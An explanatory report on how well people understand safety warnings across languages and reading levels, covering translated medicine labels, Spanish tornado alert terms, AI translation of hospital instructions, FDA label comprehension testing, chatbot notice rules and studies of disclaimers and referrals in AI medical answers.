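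The cleanest test comes from Singapore, where medicine labels are mostly in English, a language many older people can't read. Malhotra and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,414 older people to see a label in English or in two languages, with or without pictograms, and asked them 16 questions about it. The labels were otherwise similar, so the design separates the effect of the added language from other improvements. *Evaluation of the design and structure of electronic medication labels* reports that bilingual text considerably improved understanding, especially among people who didn't speak English.

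An American experiment by Bailey and colleagues (2012) also found a benefit, but it changed several things at once, so it doesn't show what translation alone would achieve. The 202 participants had limited English and spoke five other languages between them. Some received standard instructions, and others received instructions in their own language that also used simple words, numerals and four named times of day. Participants used a tray to show when they would take each medicine. Those with the new instructions understood them better, dosed more accurately and were better at combining five medicines into one daily schedule.

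In *Provision of Bilingual Dispensing Labels to Non-Native English Speakers* (2019), Herrera, Alsaif and colleagues followed patients at 12 London pharmacies that began printing labels in English and one of eight other languages, including Bengali, Polish and Somali. Before the change, 36% of 151 patients said they read their English labels always or most of the time. Four to six weeks later, 98% of the 130 who answered again had read the translated text, and 89% of those readers found it easy to understand all or most of the time.

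Among 74 patients on repeat medicines, 62% said the translation made them notice they weren't taking a medicine as the label directed. Yet in the first questionnaire, 58% of all the patients had said they always or usually took the right amount at the right time. Many of them were probably making mistakes without knowing it.

The London study relied on patients' self-reports and had no comparison group. Two of its five authors worked for Written Medicine, a company that supplies translated labels. The study also excluded people who couldn't read their preferred language, so it provides little evidence about someone like the Hausa-speaking parent, who reads little in any language.

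In a study at a US children's emergency department, 54% of Spanish-speaking parents made a dosing error, compared with 25% of English-speaking parents, according to *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a systematic review. Among the Spanish speakers, the error rate was 62% for parents who received their discharge instructions in Spanish and about half for those who received them in English. This doesn't show that Spanish instructions caused mistakes, because the study had only 146 participants and staff may have given English instructions to the parents who spoke the most English. But Spanish-speaking parents still had higher odds of an error after the researchers adjusted for the language of the instructions, income and health literacy, so translation probably doesn't solve the whole problem.

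### Tornado warnings in Spanish

The US National Weather Service uses "watch", "warning" and "advisory" as technical terms, and Spanish has no settled equivalents for them. A tornado watch means that tornadoes are possible in the area. A tornado warning means that a tornado is imminent and people should take shelter immediately. An advisory covers less serious hazards.

In 1987 a tornado struck Saragosa, a small farming town in Texas, and injured or killed 151 of its 183 residents. Many of them didn't speak English and relied on Spanish-language radio that night. *¿Aviso o Alerta?* (Trujillo-Falcón, Gaviria Pabón and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the radio translated "warning" literally, as "aviso", which did not convey an imminent threat to life. Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, the lead author, has compared the word to advice from a parent, according to NOAA, which oversees the US National Weather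 Service. Nobody can know how many people would have taken shelter if they had heard a stronger word.

The researchers asked 1,050 Spanish speakers in the United States to rate how urgent six words sounded, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The table lists the average ratings and how the weather service, the federal disaster agency FEMA and broadcasters used the words at the time.

| Spanish word | Urgency | Used for |
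|---|---|---|
| Emergencia | 4.11 | Tornado emergency (weather service) |
| Amenaza | 3.75 | Watch (some FEMA graphics, some broadcasters) |
| Alerta | 3.63 | Warning (some broadcasters) |
| Advertencia | 3.51 | Advisory (weather service); watch or warning (FEMA) |
| Aviso | 3.33 | Warning (weather service, FEMA) |
| Vigilancia | 3.27 | Watch (weather service, FEMA) |

The official Spanish word for an advisory sounded more urgent than the one for a warning, so a Spanish speaker could reasonably take the milder alert more seriously. FEMA also used "advertencia" for both a watch and a warning.

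The same survey gave people the definition of each alert and asked them to name it. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues randomly varied the Spanish terms to imitate the inconsistency people meet in practice. For the watch, 66% of 1,550 English speakers answered correctly, compared with 38% of Spanish speakers. For the warning, the figures were 79% and 60%.

The wording of the question may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Both Spanish definitions began "Esta alerta" ("this alert"), and some respondents also saw "alerta" as the answer option for a warning. They could have picked it because the words matched. That would have led them to the wrong answer for a watch but the right answer for a warning, and Spanish speakers still did worse on warnings.

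Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues argue that agencies should translate the meaning of an alert instead of its words. They recommend "vigilancia" for a watch and "alerta" for a warning, although "alerta" literally means "alert". They preferred "alerta" to the higher-scoring "amenaza" partly because people who spoke no English found it more urgent, but that group was only about 30 people, or 3% of the sample. The study measured how words sounded to online survey respondents, and the researchers leave it to future work to test whether a different word changes what people intend to do.

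Even an accurate translation may not tell people what to do. According to the paper, people who grew up in Mexico often know how to respond to earthquakes but may never have faced a tornado. Someone who learned to run outside during an earthquake might understand "seek shelter" and still not know where to go in a tornado.

The weather service now uses AI to translate its forecasts and alerts. Trujillo-Falcón told Yoksoulian (2026) of the Illinois News Bureau that bilingual forecasters used to spend up to an hour on a single translation, while the AI takes 5 to 7 minutes for some products, with "accuracy scores above 95%". The speed matters when a storm is approaching, but the accuracy score is harder to interpret. An alert that used "aviso" throughout could score well and still sound too mild. Some errors also matter more than others, and a mistake in the name of a county could be worse than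 several clumsy sentences.

Some people get no translated warning at all. In April 2025 the US National Weather Service paused its automated translations because its contract with the AI company Lilt had lapsed, according to Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025). By January 2026 the service was translating into five languages, but not nationwide, and television and radio alerts were still usually in English only, according to GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office.

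### AI translation of hospital instructions

When a child leaves hospital, the parents usually get written instructions about medicines, feeding and danger signs. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional and AI translations of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. Each set was translated both ways into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali. The researchers divided the texts into 148 short sections, and other professional translators scored each section without being told whether a person or the AI had translated it.

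The table shows how often a translation contained an error serious enough to delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, AI | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

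In Spanish, the AI made serious errors in as many sections as the professionals did. In Somali, it made them in nearly every section. Different people scored each language, so comparing the AI with professionals within a language is more reliable than comparing languages, but different scorers are unlikely to explain such a large gap between Spanish and Somali. More than half of the professionals' Chinese instruction sets also contained at least one serious error.

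Some of the mistakes were omissions. The translation of an asthma plan kept "I do not feel good" but left out the next sentence, which told the child to take rescue medicine. Other mistakes were wrong words. In "Make sure the tube is in the right place", the feeding tube became a test tube. A list of what to expect after surgery included "changes in poetry" instead of "changes in sensation". Parents would probably recognize "changes in poetry" as a mistake, but they couldn't tell from the translated asthma plan that a sentence was missing.

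The hospital used a neural machine translation system, which is built only for translating, rather than a general language model like those behind chatbots. Staff had compared the two on a couple of documents per language and preferred the translation system, partly because they feared a language model would invent content. The percentages in the table therefore don't measure how well a chatbot would translate, and models have improved quickly since. But Martos and colleagues say their results match earlier studies, one of which tested ChatGPT in 2024. Those studies found fair accuracy in widely used languages and noticeably worse results in less common ones.

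More local examples might narrow the gap, but the hospital had the fewest in the languages where it needed them most. To adapt the system, it had 1,917 approved translations in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese, and the vendor didn't allow adaptation for Somali. Among the other three languages, the hospital's bilingual staff judged that adaptation helped only with Vietnamese.

### Who would notice a mistake?

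People who can't read a translation often check it by back-translation. One translator turns the English into Somali, for example, and a second, who hasn't seen the original, turns the Somali back into English. Someone then compares the two English texts. This would probably have caught the test tube and the missing asthma instruction.

However, a bad translation can pass back-translation. "Aviso" comes back as "warning", so the two English texts match, and back-translation doesn't reveal that the Spanish sounds too mild. The better translation, "alerta", comes back as "alert" and looks like a mistake. A translation of "For external use only" could also match the original when translated back, even if most patients misread it.

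The second translator, who puts the text back into English, can also hide errors. A bilingual person who finds "once" in a Spanish label, where it means "eleven", may recognise the English word and leave it alone, so the label passes. A careful translator who finds "changes in poetry" in surgical instructions may work out what the writer meant and correct it without saying so. If the same AI model translates in both directions and wrongly pairs an English word with a Somali one, it may repeat the pairing in reverse and reproduce the original English perfectly.

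A qualified person who reads both languages can catch many of these errors, and US law requires human review of machine-translated medical documents when accuracy is essential. But such a person can be hard to find. In Nunavut, a mostly Inuit territory in northern Canada, the law requires pharmacies to offer written and spoken service in Inuit languages. *Pharmaceutical health care and Inuit language communications in Nunavut, Canada* (Romain, 2013) found that no pharmacist there was fluent in either official Inuit language. Because pharmacists couldn't verify a written translation, pharmacies relied on staff without translation training to explain the medicines aloud.

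Translation is easier to manage when a fixed set of instructions is translated in advance. *Explicit and Standardized Prescription Medicine Instructions*, from the US health agency AHRQ, describes standard instructions in Chinese, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese that speakers with limited English helped to test. Even so, the agency tells each pharmacy to confirm that a translation is valid before using it, which is hard to do if nobody there reads the language.

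A flawed AI translation may still be better than what patients get now. *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (2025) examined hospital records and found instructions in the patient's language for only 4 of 20 Spanish speakers, 2 of 20 Haitian Creole speakers and 1 of 20 Vietnamese speakers. According to Martos and colleagues, professional translation commonly takes several days, and a parent may give the wrong dose before it arrives.

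People who receive English they can't read often know to ask for help. In the London study, 77% of patients needed somebody to explain their English labels at least sometimes, but only 25% of those who read the translated labels needed help with them. This is an improvement if the translation is right, but when it is wrong, fewer people will ask a question that might have exposed the mistake.

Checking is even harder with a chatbot. When it answers the parent's question directly in Hausa, there may be no English original to compare with the reply, so the developer needs Hausa speakers to read the warning and explain what they would do in response.

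## How regulators test whether a warning is understood

When a company wants to sell a medicine without a prescription in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require it to test whether ordinary people understand the label. The company shows the label to several hundred people, asks what someone should do in a particular case, and compares the share of right answers with a target it chose beforehand. A chatbot's warning could go through a similar test, although the test would be harder to design because the chatbot's replies vary. The European Union and California both require certain chatbot notices to be clear, but neither requires such a test.

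### The FDA's method

The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) sets out the method. It is guidance, so companies may use another approach that satisfies the law. The main steps are:

1. Choose the messages that matter most. These are the ones that would do the most medical harm if people misunderstood them, such as the dose, who must not take the drug and when to stop. The company doesn't have to test everything on the label.
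2. Set a target comprehension rate for each of these messages before the study starts. The more serious the message, the higher the target. A company that chose its targets afterwards could look at a result of 78% and decide that 75% had been enough all along.
3. Include people who read poorly, and identify them with a reading test. The FDA doesn't accept years of schooling as a substitute. It suggests the REALM, the word-reading test used in Shreveport, or the TOFHLA, which suits labels that require people to work with numbers.
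4. Ask people to apply the label to a case. One of the FDA's examples is a boy who is 8 years old and weighs 52 pounds: how many teaspoons should his mother give him? People keep the label in front of them, so this isn't a memory test.
5. Pass the label only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target.

The wording of the questions can make a study's results unreliable. Half the people who guess at a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pregnant woman may take the drug, will get it right, so the interviewer also asks why. The FDA warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer pick it when it sounds responsible. Tests of a chatbot's referrals would face the same problem, since someone who had ignored the whole reply could still say that a parent should ask a doctor.

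The fifth step makes a small study harder to pass. Suppose 90 of 100 people understand a warning and the target is 80%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) method finds the lower limit by asking how low the true comprehension rate, *p*, could be before a result this good became very unlikely. It solves this equation, which sets the chance of 90 or more right answers at 2.5%:

Σ (from *k* = 90 to 100) C(100, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*) = 0.025

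The lower limit is about 82.4%, so the label passes. If 45 of 50 people understand the label, the observed rate is still 90%, but the lower limit falls to 78.2% and the label fails.

| Right answers | Observed rate | Lower limit | Passes an 80% target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68.3% | No |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.2% | No |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.4% | Yes |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.0% | Yes |

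The company therefore has a reason to recruit enough people. The FDA recommends a study large enough that, if as many people understand the label as the company expects, the label has only a 10% to 20% chance of failing.

### The naloxone label

Manufacturers of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, told the FDA that the cost and effort of consumer studies discouraged them from seeking permission to sell it without a prescription. For the first time, the agency wrote a model label itself and paid contractors to test it. *FDA labeling study helps clear path for OTC naloxone* (Oakes, 2020) reports that researchers revised the wording and pictures after interviewing 36 people, then tried out their questions on another 36.

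The main study, in 2018, included 710 people aged 15 and over. Of these, 430 were opioid users or their friends and relatives, and 237 had low literacy as measured by the REALM. Each person imagined using naloxone on a friend and talked through the steps, with the label available, before answering questions about other cases. The table shows the share who answered acceptably on each of the eight main measures, with the lower limit in brackets, as reported in the FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study*.

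| Message | Target | Everyone | Low literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% (94.0%) | 91.6% (87.3%) |
| Give a dose | 85% | 98.2% (96.9%) | 94.9% (91.3%) |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% (87.9%) | 81.4% (75.9%) |
| All three steps above | 85% | 81.1% (78.0%) | 67.5% (61.2%) |
| Repeat the dose if needed | 85% | 93.8% (91.8%) | 86.9% (81.9%) |
| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% (88.8%) | 83.1% (77.7%) |
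| What naloxone is for | 80% | 96.5% (94.9%) | 93.2% (89.3%) |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% (92.6%) | 87.3% (82.4%) |

The label met six of its eight targets. It missed the target for "Call 911 immediately", which was the highest, and the one for the combined measure, mostly because that measure included the 911 call. On the 911 instruction, 641 people answered acceptably, and about 655 were needed. Of the 69 who got it wrong, 25 never mentioned calling and 44 would have called only in certain circumstances, for instance if the friend didn't wake up. Not calling could be fatal even if the friend wakes up, because naloxone wears off sooner than most opioids and the person can relapse.

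The FDA applied its targets to the whole sample. If it had applied them to the low-literacy group alone, the label would have missed four of the eight. It missed the target for repeating the dose because the smaller group has wider confidence intervals, but for the other three, the observed rate was also below the target. Among the better readers, the label missed only the target for the combined measure, where the lower confidence limit was 84.7% against a target of 85%.

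The FDA accepted the label anyway, but encouraged manufacturers to improve the 911 instruction. Its reviewers noted that they had scored the answers strictly and that some of the 69 people (22, by their counts) had mentioned calling 911 elsewhere in the interview. Counting those 22 as correct would have met the target, but mentioning a call doesn't show that they understood it must be immediate. The reviewers also argued that giving naloxone without perfect understanding was much better than not giving it at all.

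This decision seems reasonable for a drug that saves lives and does little harm. It was less reassuring about readers with low literacy. The reviewers said they would expect that group to score about 10% lower, and they found no group of "significant concern". But the gap was 13 percentage points for the 911 call and 20 for the three steps together. When a target applies to the whole sample, high scores from good readers can offset low scores from poor readers, even if the test was meant to protect the poor readers.

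The weakest readers may have done even worse, because the study counted anyone who scored 60 or below out of 66 on the REALM as having low literacy. That includes people who read at a seventh- or eighth-grade level, and in Shreveport such people did about as well as the best readers. The study also illustrates why the FDA wants a reading test, because 72% of the adults with low literacy had finished high school.

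Scoring also made a large difference. The percentages in the table include answers the researchers considered "acceptable" as well as fully correct ones. On the purpose of naloxone, 93.2% of the low-literacy group passed, but only 39.2% gave a fully correct answer. Accepting a partial answer can be sensible if the missing part wouldn't change what the person did, but a report that 93% of people understood a warning is hard to interpret without knowing which answers were accepted.

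Cohen, Mahoney and colleagues (2020) concluded in *FDA initiative for drug facts label for over-the-counter naloxone* that manufacturers could use the label as a starting point. According to Oakes, they said that many FDA-approved labels had performed similarly on comparable measures. Missing a target therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a drug's approval.

### People can pass the test and still misuse the drug

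The FDA states that comprehension studies don't predict what consumers will do, and it tells companies not to ask participants how they would behave. To find out how people behave, a company needs an "actual use" study, in which people choose the drug and take it with as little interference as possible.

The two kinds of study can give very different results. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) describes tests of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. More than 90% of people understood individual facts on the label, such as the dose and what the drug treats. But in an actual use study, 209 people believed they could start taking it immediately, and FDA reviewers found that only three of them were right about every condition on the label, including age, cholesterol level, medical history and other medicines.

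Getting every condition right is a strict standard, and some mistakes would have been harmless. Still, the result shows how easily someone can understand each sentence but fail to put them together. Omeprazole, a heartburn drug, did much better. In its comprehension study, 91% understood that they should take it for 14 days in a row, but 21% of people in its actual use study didn't follow the recommended regimen.

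In *The Familiar OTC Drug Facts Label*, Clark Richardson, whose company runs such studies for drug manufacturers, describes other ways a warning can fail. Someone may understand it and choose to ignore it, or follow the label at first but keep taking the drug when their symptoms change. Catlin and Brass treat the results of comprehension studies as idealised estimates.

The other limit is that these tests can leave out people who can't read and understand English. The FDA wants companies to exclude as few people as possible, but it gives this as an example of an acceptable exclusion, and the naloxone study applied it. The study's results therefore reveal very little about people with limited English proficiency, and an English label could meet every target while being useless to many of them.

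These tests can also miss people who barely read English. The FDA asks for low-literacy participants who read at a fourth- to eighth-grade level, but the weakest readers in Shreveport read below that level.

### European leaflets and safety symbols

In the European Union, most of the information for patients about a medicine is in the leaflet inside the box. EU law requires companies to consult the kinds of patients who would use the medicine. The purpose, according to the European Commission's *Guidance concerning consultations with target patient groups for the package leaflet* (2006), is to show that the leaflet is readable and useful. Kim Sherwood, who assesses product information at Sweden's medicines regulator, writes in *User test* that users should be able to find the information, understand it and act on it.

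Scoring whether people can find the information is also useful. A chatbot might put a clear warning in the sixth paragraph of its reply, after the dose a parent was looking for. The parent might explain the warning well when an interviewer points to it and asks what it means, but never have read that far at home.

The European test is much smaller than the American one. It usually involves about 20 people, and a leaflet usually passes if at least 16 of them can find and understand the answer to each question. The lower limit of the exact 95% confidence interval for 16 of 20 is 56%, so this result would fall well short of an 80% target under the FDA's rule. A test of this size is better at finding bad sentences than at proving that a leaflet works. Companies also normally test one language version and then translate it, so the test largely misses the problems described in the previous section.

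The Commission later reviewed the leaflets. RAPS's *European Commission recommends changes to SmPC* quotes its conclusion that the language is "often too complex" and that older people and those with low literacy are at a particular disadvantage.

Standards for safety symbols also measure dangerous misunderstandings, which neither kind of medicine test emphasises. The American standard, ANSI Z535.3, requires at least 85% correct answers from at least 50 people, and no more than 5% "critical confusions". These are answers that could lead someone into danger, such as taking a symbol to mean the opposite of its intended meaning. The Shreveport patients who reversed the instruction not to chew their tablets made this kind of mistake. Someone who said "I don't know" would also count as wrong, but would be more likely to ask for help. International standards have used a lower pass mark for correct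 answers, about 67%.

Fifty people are too few to rule out dangerous misreadings, or critical confusions, with much confidence. If two of the 50 misread a symbol this way, it passes with a rate of 4%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to almost 14%. To show with the same confidence that the true rate was below 5%, a researcher would need about 72 people and no critical confusions.

### A comprehension test for a chatbot

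Most of the FDA's method would work for a chatbot, but its replies vary, so the developer would have to test a sample of replies as well as a sample of people.

For a parent who asks in Hausa how much paracetamol to give a child, the most important messages might be the maximum dose and the instruction to go to hospital after an overdose, even if the child seems well. The hospital instruction resembles "Call 911 immediately" in that people may be tempted to wait and see, so it deserves a high comprehension target.

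The developer would then choose groups by language and literacy. Testing English, Spanish and Hausa, with weaker and stronger readers of each, gives six groups. Each group should have to pass separately. Otherwise, English speakers' high scores could bring the overall result up to a pass even if Hausa speakers scored too low, as better readers' scores made up for weaker readers' on "Stay until help arrives" in the naloxone study.

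The REALM would be a poor way to sort the Spanish and Hausa speakers, because both languages are spelled closely enough to how they sound that someone can read a word aloud correctly without knowing what it means. A comprehension test on a short passage would be better. People who can't read at all should hear the replies, as they would if they used the chatbot by voice, and be able to replay them if the app allows it.

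To collect the replies, native speakers would write questions in the way local parents would ask them, and the developer would put these to the chatbot many times. Each participant should ideally see a different reply. If 200 people all read the same one, the study shows how well people understand that reply, and the next parent will get another. Sharing replies among readers also makes the sample less informative than it looks. The usual correction is:

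Effective sample size = number of people ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Here *m* is the number of people who read each reply, and *r* measures how similar the results are among people who read the same reply. If 200 people each read one of 20 replies, with ten people per reply, and *r* is 0.1 (an invented but plausible value), the study is about as precise as one with 105 independent readers.

Some chatbot replies will contain no warning, and others will contain a wrong one. The developer should report these separately from the comprehension rate, because a high rate doesn't make up for either problem. Experts check the facts on a drug label once, before the study, but they would need to check every chatbot reply in the sample.

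Two native speakers should score the answers in the original language, since a translator might make a confused answer sound clearer. The scorers should not know how well each participant reads. They should work from full recordings, since the FDA found discrepancies between the transcripts of its naloxone interviews and the codes based on interviewers' notes. They should also count dangerous misunderstandings separately from ordinary ones.

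Giving some participants a reply with the warning removed would also help, because people who already know that paracetamol can damage the liver will answer correctly whatever the chatbot writes. In the naloxone study, 92.5% of those who had heard of the drug understood the 911 instruction, compared with 87.7% of those who hadn't. The FDA's design has no such comparison group because it measures whether buyers understand the label, not how much they learned from it.

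Suppose the target is 80% comprehension and the true rate is 90%. If each person sees a different reply, a group needs about 140 people to have roughly a 90% chance of passing the test for one message. Six groups would need 840 people, but the chance that all six pass would be only about 53% (0.9 to the sixth power), even if the true rate is 90% in every group. Raising that chance to about 90% takes around 215 people per group, or nearly 1,300 in total, not counting the people needed for the comparison without a warning.

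A narrower margin requires far larger groups. If the true rate were 85%, each group would need about 620 people for the same 90% chance of passing one message. It would probably be cheaper to improve the warning first, through small rounds of interviews like those used to develop the naloxone label.

A large AI company could afford a study of 1,300 people but would struggle to run one in dozens of languages and repeat it whenever the model changed. The FDA may ask for a new study when a company makes a substantive change to a label, and developers often replace their chatbots' underlying models within months. A more practical option might be to write fixed warnings for the few most dangerous situations, test them in each language, and have the chatbot insert them word for word. The chatbot would be less able to tailor the warning to the parent's question, but the developer would know that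 people understood it.

### What the law requires

According to the FDA, US regulations require nonprescription drug labels to use terms likely to be understood by "the ordinary individual, including individuals of low comprehension". A label that only good readers can follow therefore falls short. The FDA can demand a comprehension study, but it doesn't always do so, and Catlin and Brass complain that people frequently recommend adding warnings to labels without testing them. The standard doesn't specify a language other than English, and the FDA accepts English-only studies, so a company can satisfy the agency without testing anyone who needs another language.

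Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires developers to make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Such a notice is closer to a disclaimer than a warning.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a notice as clear if people can notice it, understand it easily and access it. The Commission recommends simpler wording for people with lower digital literacy and says chatbots will probably need to repeat the notice for people with lower literacy. But its definition of "clear" doesn't set a target comprehension rate or require testing the notice on anyone. The guidelines mention the country's official language only for notices aimed at children, so a Somali-speaking child in Sweden could get the notice in Swedish.

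These guidelines aren't binding, but a company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A comprehension study, even if none was required, would presumably help a developer accused of writing an unclear notice to defend itself to the regulator.

The Commission designed icons for labelling AI-generated content and tested them on users, who did better when a word such as "modified" accompanied the basic icon, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026). The research on medicine labels also found that icons worked best alongside plain text. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, had argued that labels for AI content should be tested with users before anyone deploys them.

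| Rule | What people must be told | Must the company test understanding? | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nonprescription drug labels | Uses, directions, warnings and side effects | Sometimes, if the FDA asks | Studies may exclude people who can't read English |
| EU AI Act, Article 50, chatbot notices | That they are interacting with AI | No test in the definition of "clear" | Official language, for notices aimed at children |
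| California, companion chatbots | That the chatbot isn't human, and where to get help in a crisis | No test in these duties | None named in these duties |

The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, a law on companion chatbots, goes further than Article 50 by requiring referrals to crisis services. An operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a service such as a suicide hotline. It must publish details of that procedure, so outsiders can check whether one exists. The operator must also give a "clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

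The wording of these duties doesn't mention the user's language or reading level. If a teenager wrote about suicide in Spanish and the chatbot replied with a hotline number and a paragraph of difficult English, the operator could argue that it had made the referral. A court might disagree, but only long after the teenager needed help.

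## How often AI answers carry disclaimers or referrals

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that disclaimers had almost disappeared from models' medical answers by 2025. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) found that 97% of answers collected in July 2025 advised the user to see a medical professional. These findings can both be right because the first study counted disclaimers, while the second mostly counted referrals.

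### What each study counted

Sharma and colleagues collected 500 medical questions that people often search for online, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. In early 2025 they asked models from 2022 onwards each question three times, then searched the answers for phrases such as "I am an AI". They didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, because it doesn't mention the model's own limits.

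By this definition, 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model had a disclaimer, compared with 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The yearly averages are rough because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 57.2% while most of its rivals were far lower. But the rate also fell within one company's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

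Disclaimers in answers about medicines had little room to decline because they were already rare. GPT-3.5 Turbo put a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. A parent asking about paracetamol in 2022 would probably not have seen one.

Reis started with 1,000 questions that patients had sent to doctors on consultation websites and kept the 227 in which someone described undiagnosed symptoms and hadn't yet seen a doctor in person. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 each answered all 227, giving 908 answers. One would expect a chatbot to refer people with unexplained symptoms in particular, so the 97% may not apply to a question about a dose.

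Each answer got a score from 1 to 5. The table applies the scale to the feverish child, with invented examples.

| Reis's category | Example | Disclaimer, by Sharma's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No disclaimer | "Use the dose on the packet for the child's weight." | No |
| 2. General disclaimer | "I am not a doctor, and this can't replace medical advice." | Yes |
| 3. Differentiated referral | "If the fever lasts more than three days, see a doctor." | No |
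| 4. Explicit referral | "Take the child to a doctor." | No |
| 5. Urgent referral | "Take the child to hospital now." | No |

Reis scores an answer by the highest category that appears anywhere in it. If a chatbot gave the parent the sentences from rows 1, 2 and 3 together, Sharma and colleagues would record a disclaimer and Reis would record a 3. If the chatbot left out the sentence about not being a doctor, Sharma and colleagues would record no disclaimer, but Reis would still record a 3. Reis's 97% is therefore compatible with any disclaimer rate from zero to nearly 100%.

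Both studies tested Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers to medical questions, and Reis put 89% of its answers in the top two categories.

Neither study counted warnings such as "Too much paracetamol can destroy a child's liver", which aren't disclaimers or referrals. An answer with that warning and no other caution would get Reis's lowest score.

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) counted disclaimers and referrals in the same set of answers. They gave 41 models 19 descriptions of people with mental health problems or ordinary distress, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person described. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% recommended a professional and 11% had a disclaimer. When the description seemed to come from a relative or the person described, 95% recommended a professional.

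Their results also show that some models still use disclaimers often. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included them in 91% of answers and Grok 4.5 in about half of its answers to patients, while twenty-one models used them in fewer than 2%. The referral rate is only approximate. In a sample that people also checked, the judge model found referrals in 85% of answers and the human coders found them in 74%. Two coders agreed with each other only 77% of the time.

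### How far the judge model agreed with doctors

Reis also used a judge model, GPT-4o, to score the answers. To check it, two doctors independently scored 240 of them, and Reis measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Reis weighted each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 2 and 5 counts nine times as much as one between 4 and 5.

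| Model that wrote the answers | Judge and doctors | Doctor and doctor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.558 | 0.756 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.602 | 0.583 |
| Grok 3 | 0.415 | 0.714 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.707 | 0.756 |

The judge agreed with the doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other on Claude's answers, but much less well on Grok's. Grok's answers were the longest, averaging 785 words against Claude's 215, which may have made the strongest advice harder for the judge to identify, though Reis didn't test this.

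Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so a kappa of 0.415 doesn't mean that the judge was right 41.5% of the time. If two raters each give 90% of answers a 4 and the rest a 5, chance alone would make them agree on 82% of answers (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Reis's scores were similarly bunched, which can lower kappa even when raters usually agree.

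The doctors used category 3 more often than the judge did. If the judge sometimes classified "see a doctor if it gets worse" as "see a doctor", it overstated the share of explicit referrals. This would not affect the 97% figure, which includes both kinds of referral.

### Referrals with the wrong urgency

All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions, but a referral can still be too weak for an emergency. GPT-4o gave 23 urgent referrals, two of them for questions that human raters had classed as low urgency. So at most 21 of the 40 high-urgency questions got an urgent referral from GPT-4o. The other 19 or more answers would not have told people who needed care quickly to hurry, yet nearly all of them still count towards the 97%.

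*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and more urgent than necessary in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

### Does the missing disclaimer matter?

There is a reasonable case that disclaimers don't matter much. Unlike a referral, a disclaimer gives the parent nothing to do. Reis treats disclaimers as a step towards referrals and argues that a referral usually implies the disclaimer. Most people whom a chatbot sends to a doctor will presumably understand that the chatbot isn't a doctor. A disclaimer that appears in every answer also can't help people tell good answers from bad ones, even if they read it.

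The opposing argument is that a referral addresses the illness and doesn't warn that the answer itself may be wrong. For example, a reply might tell a parent to give twice the safe dose and add, "If the fever lasts more than three days, see a doctor." The parent could follow the referral and still give the wrong dose that night, because it doesn't suggest checking the dose.

Sharma and colleagues found that models that read medical images more accurately used fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). It makes some sense to drop disclaimers as answers improve, but only in the languages where the answers have improved. A model that does well in English but badly in Hausa might drop disclaimers in both.

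Losing the generic disclaimer seems to matter little for English speakers who get a clear referral. It would matter more where the answers are less reliable, but even there a specific check would be better. For example, "I may have this number wrong, so ask someone to read you the dose on the packet" includes the same warning and gives a parent who reads little a way to check the dose.

### Cautions in other languages

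Both main studies used only English questions. Nobody has repeated either across many languages, so the evidence on other languages comes from smaller studies that measured somewhat different things.

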